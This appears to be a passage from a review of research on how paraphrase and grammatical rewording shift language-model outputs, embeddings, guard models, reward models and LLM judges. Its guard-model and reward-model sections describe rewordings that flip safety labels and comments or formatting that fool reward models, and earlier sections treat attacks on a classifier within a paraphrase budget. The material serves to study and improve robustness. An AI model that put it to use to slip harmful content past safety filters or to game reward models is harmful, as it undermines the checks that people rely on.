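Changing a sentence's voice moved the scores about 40% to 50% as much as switching to a different policy. The larger model in each family was more stable. In all four models, sentences rearranged for emphasis, such as "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request", moved the scores more than passives did. Replacing "request" with "make a request for" moved them least.

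Some of the passive sentences are awkward, which may explain part of the shift. For example, the vaccination statement became "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events", which literally attributes an ability to the certificate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in meaning may remain despite their checks.

Huang and colleagues used activation patching, a form of causal tracing, to locate the effect. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers first ran the model on the original statement and stored its activations at the last token of the prompt. Then they ran it on the rewritten statement and replaced one component's activations with the stored ones. If the model then gives its original answer, the stored activations contained enough information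 to restore it.

They measured the result with a restoration score,

R = 1 − d(patched, original) / d(rewritten, original),

where d is the distance between two sets of probabilities for the seven possible answers. It counts how many points along the scale the probability has to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. If the passive shifts a model's answers by one point and patching reduces the difference to 0.2 points, R is 0.8.

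Huang and colleagues traced the effect of the passive voice only in Gemma-3-4B, because the other models rarely switched between agreeing and disagreeing when the voice changed. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer restored the original answer best, while replacing only one of the layer's two main parts had a much weaker effect. The pattern was broadly the same for passives, sentences rearranged for emphasis and negated statements, so there is no sign of a separate mechanism for voice.

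Unlike a correlation, this method can show that a set of activations is sufficient to restore an answer. But as Huang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show where the difference between active and passive first arose. Success in the last layers is also partly guaranteed. The model computes its answer from the final layer's output at the last token, so replacing that output has to restore the original answer completely. The weaker effect of early replacements is more informative. Later layers can still take in information from the rest of the passive sentence after these replacements, which suggests that much of the difference reaches the last token only in the middle layers.

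### Features that stay stable under paraphrase

Even if a model's answer changes between active and passive voice, the model may still contain information that stays the same. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong searched for such information in nine language models. They used 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, such as the questions about France described earlier.

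An embedding is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a rewrite moves the point. For each group, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for directions in which a change of meaning moves the point a long way and a paraphrase hardly moves it. They scored a direction v by the ratio

λ(v) = (vᵀ S_changed v) / (vᵀ S_same v).

The numerator is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, and the denominator is the same average for paraphrases. If these are 4 and 0.1, the ratio is 40, and v is a good candidate for a feature that changes with meaning but not with wording. In an example from Llama 3, the highest ratios were in the middle and late layers.

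Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether the model uses the selected directions, since a high ratio doesn't prove that it does. They replaced the part of a sentence's embedding that lies along those directions with the same part from another sentence. They then measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. They ran this test on different sentences from the ones they used to find the directions.

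| Source of the replacement | Change in predictions, range over nine models |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 |
| A sentence from the same group with a different meaning | 0.337–0.427 |
| A sentence from another group | 0.974–0.986 |

In every model, a replacement from the same group but with a different meaning had 8 to 10 times the effect of a paraphrase. Paraphrases had a smaller effect partly because the method selects directions along which they barely differ, so the swap exchanges nearly equal numbers. The larger effects of replacements with a different meaning are better evidence, because they show that later layers use these directions to choose the next token.

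The directions are specific to each group of sentences, so one set can't be used to filter the grammar out of any new text. The rest of the embedding probably contains some of the meaning as well as grammar and style. When Dasgupta and colleagues swapped that part instead, the predictions changed by similar amounts whether the replacement came from a paraphrase or from a sentence with a different meaning. Their paraphrases also varied vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so the results don't isolate the effect of syntax.

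A classifier built on a model's embeddings may use features that change under paraphrase, even if the embeddings also contain features that don't. Training gives weight to any direction that helps predict the labels. If 80% of the negative reviews contain a passive and far fewer of the positive ones do, a direction that distinguishes passive from active sentences will help, and the classifier will probably use it alongside the directions that track meaning.

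## When does a model's geometry allow a paraphrase to flip its prediction?

For a classifier with the score s(x) = w·e(x) + b, the embeddings where the score is zero form the decision boundary. A text's margin is the distance from its embedding to this boundary:

γ(x) = |s(x)| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The division is necessary because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary. From here on, w has length 1, so the margin is just the size of the score.

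A paraphrase can flip the prediction only if it moves the embedding at least as far as the margin, toward the decision boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate how far a small change to a text can move its embedding while a second model still scores the new text as close in meaning to the original.

### Two models and two distances

The second model is a reference similarity model whose embedding, r(x), has length 1. The attacker may use any rewrite x′ for which ‖r(x′) − r(x)‖ ≤ η. The attacker's budget, η, corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 1 − η²/2, so a budget of 0.1 requires a similarity of at least 0.995, and a budget of 0.5 requires at least 0.875. The best rewrites for the attacker change e a lot while barely changing r.

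In an older version of this idea, a human judge replaces the reference model. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) proves that, under a continuity assumption, a classifier is robust exactly when any two inputs that are close for the judge are also close for the classifier. A single unnecessary feature can break this condition, however accurate the classifier is. A direction that separates active from passive sentences could be such a feature, because an attacker can move the embedding along it without affecting a judge who ignores grammatical voice.

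Using a model instead of a person makes the distances easy to calculate, but the model's errors make some of them wrong. For example, a reference model that ignores word order puts no distance between "The bank sued the regulator" and "The regulator sued the bank", so an attacker is free to swap the nouns. If the classifier's label then changes, the swap counts as a successful attack even if the new label is correct, as with second-order adversarial examples. The theory therefore measures how much two models disagree but can't identify which one is wrong.

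### The largest movement within a budget

Since text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari replace it with a continuous approximation around one sentence. Let u be a list of numbers, each giving the amount of one kind of change, with u = 0 for the original. For small u, both embeddings move nearly in proportion to it:

e(u) − e(0) ≈ J_e u and r(u) − r(0) ≈ J_r u.

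The matrices J_e and J_r contain the rates at which each embedding changes. The squared distances moved are then

‖J_e u‖² = uᵀAu, with A = J_eᵀJ_e,

‖J_r u‖² = uᵀBu, with B = J_rᵀJ_r.

The attacker tries to maximize uᵀAu, the squared movement in the attacked model, while keeping uᵀBu, the squared movement in the reference model, at or below η².

Doubling u multiplies both quantities by four, so their ratio depends only on the direction of u. The attacker should choose the direction with the highest ratio,

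λ* = max uᵀAu / uᵀBu,

and go as far as the budget allows, to the point where uᵀBu = η². The squared movement is then η²λ*, so the greatest possible movement is η√λ*. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call λ* the attackability index.

We can find λ* without trying every direction. At the best direction, the derivative of the ratio is zero, which gives the equation

Au = λBu.

The values of λ for which this has a nonzero solution u are the generalised eigenvalues of A and B, and λ* is the largest of them. The method requires every change in u to move the reference embedding. If some change moves e but not r, as with the swapped nouns, the ratio has no upper limit.

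For example, suppose there are two kinds of change, with

A = diag(9, 1), B = diag(1, 4) and η = 0.1,

where diag lists the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and all its other entries are zero. The attacker has to maximise 9u₁² + u₂² while keeping u₁² + 4u₂² at or below 0.01. The first kind of change has a ratio of 9/1 = 9 and the second a ratio of 1/4, so λ* = 9. Spending the whole budget on the first gives u = (0.1, 0) and moves the embedding by 0.1 × √9 = 0.3. Spending it all on the second gives u = (0, 0.05) and a movement of only 0.05.

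If the margin is 0.4, no change within the budget can reach the boundary, so the prediction is safe in this approximation. A margin of 0.25 is less than the greatest movement, but the prediction flips only if the boundary lies in a suitable direction. The greatest movement towards the boundary is η√Σ, where

Σ = wᵀ J_e B⁻¹ J_eᵀ w.

Σ is never larger than λ*. In the approximation, a paraphrase can flip the prediction exactly when η√Σ is greater than the margin. The table continues the example with J_e = diag(3, 1).

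| Direction of the boundary, w | Greatest movement towards it | Margin of 0.25 | Margin of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis, (1, 0) | 0.30 | Can be crossed | Safe |
| Diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.22 | Safe | Safe |
| Second axis, (0, 1) | 0.05 | Safe | Safe |

The index λ* therefore gives a guarantee that holds for any boundary direction, but it can be far too cautious for a particular classifier.

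Low sensitivity can also be a problem, because a classifier may keep its prediction when a text's meaning changes. *Geometry matters* (2020) measures sensitivity with a related eigenvalue, based on how quickly a classifier's output changes near a text. Changing a name, or replacing one word with a synonym, could flip predictions for film reviews with large eigenvalues. For reviews with small eigenvalues, the prediction stayed the same even when several words were replaced with their antonyms.

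### A test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, with a small Sentence-BERT model as the reference. They drew 200 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial sentences with human sentiment labels, using only sentences on which all the annotators agreed. The test used the 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly. Because FinBERT has three labels, they measured the margin between the correct label and the closest other label.

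Two methods made the text continuous. The first replaced each token with a weighted mixture of all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, so that the mixture could change by tiny amounts. The second used real paraphrases, generated with the attack from Leippold and Can Turetken, with a median of 35 per sentence. In this second method, each number in u was the weight given to one paraphrase's movement. This version worked for 185 sentences.

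For FinBERT, the direction towards the decision boundary was far from the direction of greatest movement. For the median sentence, λ* was about 110 times as large as Σ with token mixtures and about 30 times as large with paraphrases. By the square roots of these ratios, the greatest movement in any direction was about 11 times the greatest movement towards the boundary with token mixtures and about 5 times with paraphrases. Guarantees based on λ* therefore could not rule out a flip for any sentence, even at small budgets.

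The paraphrase version of the theory, which uses Σ instead, predicted that 97% of sentences could be flipped at the largest budgets. In a search of the real paraphrases, about 11% of sentences had a flip with 4 paraphrases per sentence, about 31% with 25, and about 39% with all of them.

Part of this gap is due to the small number of paraphrases, but the theory also assumes the attacker can combine their movements freely, for example by adding half of one paraphrase's movement to another's and subtracting that of a third paraphrase. Such a combination may nearly cancel out in Sentence-BERT while still moving FinBERT's embedding, even if no actual sentence produces it. The 97% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many sentences have a real paraphrase that flips the prediction.

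The theory did better at ranking sentences. The smallest budget that should flip a prediction is

Z = γ / √Σ,

so a low Z marks a sentence as fragile. Z separated sentences that had a flipping paraphrase within the median budget from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.91. Its rank correlation with the distance to the nearest flipping paraphrase was 0.58. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude that Z is useful for screening, but not for predicting the exact distance at which a sentence will flip.

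This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Z was calculated from FinBERT's embeddings of the same paraphrases whose flips it was supposed to predict. Anyone with those embeddings can already work out FinBERT's labels for the paraphrases. A stronger test would calculate Z from one set of paraphrases and predict flips in another. It would also compare Z with the margin alone, which requires no paraphrases and might rank the sentences nearly as well.

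The sample size reported for the correlation, 184, is also puzzling. The correlation should cover only sentences that flipped, which would be about 72 (39% of 185). Some of the extra flips may have needed a larger budget than the search allowed.

In every case, Z, the smallest theoretical budget for flipping the prediction, was smaller than the distance at which a real paraphrase flipped it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute this to large changes moving FinBERT's embedding less than proportionally. But their method almost guarantees the result. A paraphrase that flips the prediction is one of the movements available to the theoretical attacker, so Z can hardly exceed that paraphrase's distance.

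### Small steps, large rewrites

The formula assumes that movement is proportional to u, which holds only for small changes. In the test with token mixtures, the proportional model was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03 (a cosine similarity of 0.9996). The nearest real paraphrases were at about 0.25 (a similarity of 0.97), roughly eight times beyond that limit. This comparison is rough, because the test started from mixtures in which the original token had only 42% of the weight.

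Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a limit on the error. If C bounds how sharply the classifier's embedding can curve and β is the smallest eigenvalue of B, the error in the movement towards the boundary is at most

Cη² / (2β).

In the example above, β is 1. If C is 4, the error is at most 0.02 for a budget of 0.1, so the verdicts for a boundary along the first axis still hold. Raising the budget to 0.5 makes the predicted movement five times as large, but the maximum error 25 times as large, at 0.5. A small β loosens the limit further. β is small when some change barely moves the reference embedding, and attackers look for such changes.

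The approximation fits grammatical changes especially badly. The token mixtures keep the number of tokens fixed, so they can't turn "The bank sued the regulator" into "The regulator was sued by the bank", which has two more words. Moving a clause can preserve the length, but it changes the token at many positions at once. The paraphrase version can include such a rewrite, but only as a single distant point, with no small steps leading to it. The theory therefore can't explain why moving "in watching the child suffer" to the front of a review changed its predicted sentiment.

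A failed search doesn't prove that a prediction is safe, because it rules out only the paraphrases tried. A single paraphrase that stays within the budget and flips the prediction is enough to show that the classifier is vulnerable. If a search fails on all of 300 randomly chosen sentences, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on less than about 1% of similar sentences, but a better search might still succeed on many of them.

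A failed search for a flip guarantees that none exists only if the candidates cover the whole region within the budget. With q independent kinds of change, placing a candidate within half the budget of every point in that region takes at least 2^q candidates. The token-mixture test used 32 random directions, so it would need over four billion. An attacker may need only one line of candidates towards the boundary.

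### How smooth are clouds of paraphrases?

The approximation also assumes that embeddings vary smoothly around a sentence. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the related assumption that the embeddings near each token in four language models lie on a smooth surface without very sharp bends. They rejected it for 33 to 68 tokens per model, or roughly 0.1% of each vocabulary. The other tokens may not lie on smooth surfaces either, since the test can only find evidence against smoothness.

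Robinson and colleagues argue that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable outputs, but they didn't test this. Their result suggests that replacing one real token with a neighbouring one may not behave like a small step along the smooth path that the FinBERT calculation creates by mixing token embeddings. It isn't a direct objection to the calculation itself.

Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, studied whole sentences. He used three templates with four gaps each, such as "The minister … that the … would bring … for …", and filled each gap with one of 18 related words or phrases. Varying all four gaps gave 104,976 sentences per template, whose embeddings he calls a cloud. He fitted flat, quadratic and cubic surfaces to each cloud. The errors below measure how far the points are from satisfying each surface's equation,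 so they aren't distances in the embedding space.

| Template | Flat surface | Quadratic surface | Cubic surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | 0.230 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Teacher | 0.158 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Doctor | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The clouds also varied in far fewer directions than the embedding space allows. Of the 768 dimensions, 10 to 12 accounted for 90% of the variance when one gap changed, and 36 or 37 did when all four changed.

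These results make local smoothness plausible for changes of vocabulary, but they are evidence against the proportional approximation, because a curved surface fits the clouds much better than a flat one. Curvature matters little over a tiny step but much more over the distance between real paraphrases. Bedratyuk found the same advantage for quadratic surfaces with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the Sentence-BERT model used as the reference in the FinBERT test, but did not examine FinBERT's own embedding.

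A good fit is limited evidence of smoothness. A finite set of points has no curvature of its own, so any curvature is a property of the fitted surface. When only one gap varies, a quadratic surface in 10 dimensions has 66 coefficients to fit just 18 points, and Bedratyuk warns against treating the resulting near-zero errors as evidence. The curved surfaces also did better on held-out sentences, which is stronger evidence. But those sentences use the same 18 choices per gap as the rest of the cloud, so the result doesn't show that a new choice would land near the surface.

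The templates also fix the grammar, so the clouds contain no passives or moved clauses. The experiment would be hard to repeat for structural invariance, because few short sentences have even 66 grammatical variants with the same content words.

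## How stable are safety filters, reward models and language models used as judges?

Chatbot developers use classifiers to check and improve what their chatbots write. A guard model labels a message safe or unsafe. A reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A judge is a general-purpose language model that grades responses according to written instructions. If the outputs of these classifiers depend on wording as well as meaning, a guard model may block a harmful answer in one wording but allow it in another, and a chatbot may learn whatever style the reward model scores higher.

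### Six guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested a larger and a smaller version of each of three open guard models: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each model estimates the probability that a response is safe, and 0.5 or more counts as "safe". The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses, paraphrased them and decided which paraphrases had kept the meaning.

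On a standard collection of sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs Qwen accepted were close in meaning (rated at least 4 on a scale of 0 to 5). Keeping only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but then it found less than 7% of the true matches. Real paraphrases are probably easier to check, since more of them are true matches. But one published "paraphrase" turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 with this rewording.

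The paper's opening example has a similar problem. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Only the second sentence implies that the user asked for something unsafe, so the two don't mean the same thing. Both are harmless refusals, though, so "unsafe" is still the wrong label.

Pinneri and Louizos count an original response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the other label. This resembles a broken rate, except that they did not check whether the original label was correct. They sort the originals into three bins by score: confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). For Llama Guard 8B, the flip rates in these bins were 50%, 83.33% and 0.25%. The headline figure of 44.53% is the unweighted average of the three.

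The 44.53% average doesn't describe the whole test set, because it weights all bins equally and they differed greatly in size. The paper doesn't give the bin sizes, but other rates in its appendix allow an estimate. Of the responses that Llama Guard 8B scored below 0.5, 59.09% flipped, which fits 13 out of 22. Another rate for the same model is 0.05%, which requires at least about 1,800 responses. The model therefore probably rated only about 1% of the originals unsafe. Of those it rated safe, 0.54% flipped, so about 1.2% of all originals flipped. If the true count was 26 out of 44, the overall share could be as high as 2%, still far below the average.

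The high flip rate among responses rated unsafe still matters, because a filter exists to catch those few. But the rate is based on about 22 responses, and without human labels we can't tell whether the model was wrong about the original or the paraphrase.

Another result in the paper shows how misleading the three-bin average can be. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, which can move scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so, as Pinneri and Louizos point out, it can't change any labels. Yet it cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.82% to 1.07%, because it moved most of the stable responses into the ambiguous bin.

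### Training guard models on sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to give paraphrases similar scores, without using any human labels. For a set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they chose a target p̂ and minimised the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

This formula doesn't reward correct labels, so the result depends heavily on the target. The obvious target is the mean score across paraphrases. If five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, the model rates three of them unsafe, but the mean is 0.55, so training would pull all five toward "safe". The models also rated nearly all the responses safe before training, so most of the other targets were on the safe side too. After training on the mean, some models no longer rated anything confidently unsafe. Their flip rates were very low, but their accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails,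 a benchmark with human safety labels. This is a milder version of what happened to MedGemma, which ended up always answering "Yes".

The target that Pinneri and Louizos recommend depends on how the scores in a set are spread. They convert the scores to log-odds and calculate the skewness from the quartiles:

B = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetrical. In the example above, B is about 0.7, so the target is 0.30, and training pulls the two high scores down towards the other three.

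The table shows flip rates in percent before and after this training. The last two columns divide the originals only at the 0.5 threshold.

| Guard model | Three-bin average | Originals rated unsafe | Originals rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.3 | 1.5 → 2.3 |
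| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 |

The three-bin average fell for every model, by 59% overall. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five models and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth. ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50%, about what random guessing would achieve. But in five of the six models, flips became more common among originals rated safe, which are nearly all the originals.

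Even among originals rated unsafe, stability may have improved less than the drop in the flip rate suggests. For Llama Guard 1B, the simplest counts that fit the published rates are 31 flips among 39 originals before training and 32 among 87 afterwards. If these are right, the number of flips hardly changed, and the rate fell because the model rated more originals unsafe. The 40th-percentile target could have caused this, since it is slightly below the middle of a set and pushes scores towards "unsafe". On the same counts, the share of all originals that flipped would have risen from about 3% to about 4%. It is hard to call the new model more stable, though the change may still be worthwhile because the model was more accurate on BeaverTails.

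Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. Among confidently unsafe originals, training lowered the flip rate for all six models. Among confidently safe ones, it lowered the rate for three models, with the largest drop for Granite Guardian 2B (from 49.44% to 30.29%). It raised the rate for Llama Guard 8B (from 6.47% to 10.04%), Llama Guard 1B (from 13.26% to 17.04%) and Granite Guardian 8B (from 18.90% to 26.85%). They conclude that the gains carry over to new styles, but the evidence for safe responses is evenly split.

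### Reward models

A reward model's mistakes can affect a chatbot's overall behaviour, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, whereas a guard model's mistake affects only one message. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model is correct if it gives the better response the higher score. The study applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking, including typos, added punctuation and paraphrase.

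For the paraphrase test, Llama-3-70B rewrote the prompt and both responses. "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the better answer, "Dolphin and shark", became "Shark and dolphin". Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model from 91% to 75%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 92% to 82%. Deleting a random word from each text lowered accuracy by only about two points for the smaller model and one point for the larger.

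Some of the paraphrases may have changed which response was better. In the ocean example, the worse response lists three animals although the prompt asks for two. A paraphrase that dropped one animal would remove the fault. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale.

Two of their other tests avoid this difficulty. In the original maths problems, the correct solution always boxed its final answer, and the incorrect one always put it after the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, so it had evidently learned to favour the box. The second test added the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the incorrect one. Comments don't change what a program does, but the same model's accuracy fell from 93% to 22%, far below what random guessing would achieve.

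Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrased responses similar scores. If s is the human score for response y to prompt x, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, the model R minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))².

They set α to 10. Unlike the guard-model formula, this one includes a term for score accuracy, so a model can't do well by giving everything the same score. The table compares the result with ordinary training.

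| Type of prompt | Accuracy on originals, ordinary → new | Loss under paraphrase, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 5.0 → 1.4 points |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 6.6 → 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 11.8 → 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 4.9 → 5.5 points |

The new model lost much less accuracy under paraphrase than the ordinary model on ordinary chat and safety prompts, but not on the other two types. On hard chat prompts, it was about 60% accurate after paraphrasing, compared with 64% for the ordinary model, because it started lower. Its main advantage was on other kinds of change, which it had never seen in training. On chat prompts, those changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the ordinary model.

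When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, rated the new model's choices better in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with human judges.

### Judges with reworded instructions

A judge reads instructions as well as a response, so rewording the instructions can also change its verdict. But language models sometimes give different answers to exactly the same prompt, and a fair test has to separate this noise from the effect of wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did so with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw every item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and saw each wording twice. The cost of rewording is

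Δ = (agreement between wordings) − (agreement with itself on the same wording).

On average, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Agreement fell by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Much of that drop came from the five-point scale, which offers more chances to move to a neighbouring answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points.

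The judges included several models from 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the most stable, losing 1.6 points on facts and 6.2 on coherence. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.0 points on facts and 18.0 on coherence. The effects are small for yes-or-no questions, but a single coherence rating from Opus would have changed with the wording about a quarter of the time. No independent reviewer confirmed that the wordings were equivalent, but there are only 20, so readers can check them.

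A value of Δ near zero can also come from a very noisy judge. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 0.2 points on coherence, but its self-agreement on identical prompts was just 63%, so there was little agreement for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results with self-agreement below 90% from their averages. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the verdicts had become less reliable.

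Small changes in the wording of a judge's instructions can alter published safety results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six chatbots' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Among versions that differed only in surface wording, the share judged harmful varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

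Most of this instability came from requests involving copyright, where the share judged harmful moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. People can disagree about whether a loose retelling of a copyrighted text is harmful, so the wording may have decided cases that had no clear answer. Zhang had no human labels, so can't say which version was most accurate.

A good judge should also change its verdict when the meaning of the rules changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements on judges that read a safety policy and decide whether an AI agent has broken it. Some rewrites changed only the policy's syntax, its vocabulary or the position of its exceptions, and three annotators certified that these kept the policy's meaning. Other rewrites made a strict policy lenient. The four main judges were small commercial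 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal noise, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four judges. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should. The real policy changes therefore had at least three times the effect of the equivalent rewrites, which seems to contradict Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to both.

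They also tested a much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, and found that equivalent rewrites of the policy caused no more flips than repeating the prompt. They still criticise the model because 31% of its flips were on clear cases with an equivalent policy, but noise alone could explain those flips.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a much worse result for sensitivity. It reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the chatbot's responses. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one chatbot and 32.2% for another. Some unchanged verdicts may be correct, depending on how the criteria were reversed. For example, a response that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor".

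*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) describes an extreme case of stability without sensitivity in models that answer questions about medical images. LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate of only 1.5% on one set of X-rays, but its answers to the other 98.5% of questions did not depend on the image.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, studied a narrower change of grammar: whether a model's moral judgement survives when a proposal contains "not" or an "even if" clause. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he knows of a business that would be easy to break into. The model has to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

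- "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store."
- "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store."

Agreeing with the first or third proposal counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing with the second or fourth. Each model answered each proposal 30 times. If P(f) is the share of answers to proposal f that endorse the action, the variation index is

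SVI = max P(f) − min P(f).

A model that endorses the action 20% of the time under one proposal and 70% under another has an index of at least 0.5. The average over all models and dilemmas was 0.52. Individual models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B, with GPT-5.1 at 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. (The paper reports 39,975 decisions, but 23 models could have produced at most 38,640. The larger number includes three models that the analysis left out.)

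The index is meaningful only if the four proposals are logically equivalent, and they aren't. The first recommends robbery outright, while under the third, saving the daughter matters more than avoiding robbery if robbery is the only way. Someone who thinks the family should first try a loan or a charity can accept the third and reject the first without contradiction. The two would lead to the same answer if robbery were the only way to pay for the surgery, but the dilemma doesn't include that condition. Elkins and Chun required only that the action serve the goal.

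"Should" and "should not" cause a similar problem. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can disagree both that they should do it and that they should not. The scoring treats the first answer as rejecting the action and the second as endorsing it. A model that always gave these answers would get the maximum index of 1, even though its opinion is coherent. The prompt doesn't rule out this ordinary reading of "should not", although it calls each proposal a "decision", which might lead a model to read the phrase as a choice not to act.

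The table shows how often each group of models endorsed the action, averaged over the 14 dilemmas.

| Form of the proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do the action | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| Should not do the action | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| Goal, even if it takes the action | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| Not the goal, if it takes the action | 49% | 61% | 97% |

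All three groups endorsed the action most often under the last form, which asks the model to agree, for example, that a father should not save his daughter. A model could easily disagree with that without approving of robbery.

Elkins and Chun think that the small open models overlook the word "not". These models gave similar answers to opposite proposals, disagreeing with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time. But they also disagreed with the other two forms more than half the time, and a model that disagreed with everything would have an index of 1 even if it overlooked no words. Either way, the small models' answers are a poor guide to any stable opinion. The US commercial models disagreed with "should" 75% of the time and with "should not" only 40% of the time, so "not" clearly affected their answers.

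Random variation also raises the index, because the index is the gap between the highest and lowest of four estimates. With 30 answers per proposal, a model that had a 50% chance of endorsing the action under every proposal would score about 0.19 on average, just under the 0.2 threshold below which Elkins and Chun call a model robust. The average of 0.52 is much too large to be noise, but it mixes real inconsistency with reasonable responses to differences between the proposals. We can't tell from the published figures how much of it is inconsistency.

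### Does reasoning make answers more stable?

A model that works through a problem before answering might be less likely to miss a "not". Elkins and Chun compared two models with versions that reason first. With reasoning, the index fell from 0.48 to 0.23 for Grok 4.1 Fast, but only from 0.39 to 0.32 for Kimi K2. The ordinary versions also had to explain their answers, but the required format put the decision first, so the explanation could not affect it.

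Large increases and decreases on individual topics partly cancel out in the averages. With reasoning, Grok's index fell from 0.50 to 0.05 on the legal dilemmas but rose from 0 to 0.57 on those about war. Kimi's rose from 0.05 to 0.40 on law and fell from 0.58 to 0.15 on war. Each of these figures covers only two dilemmas, and the paired versions may differ in training as well as in reasoning.

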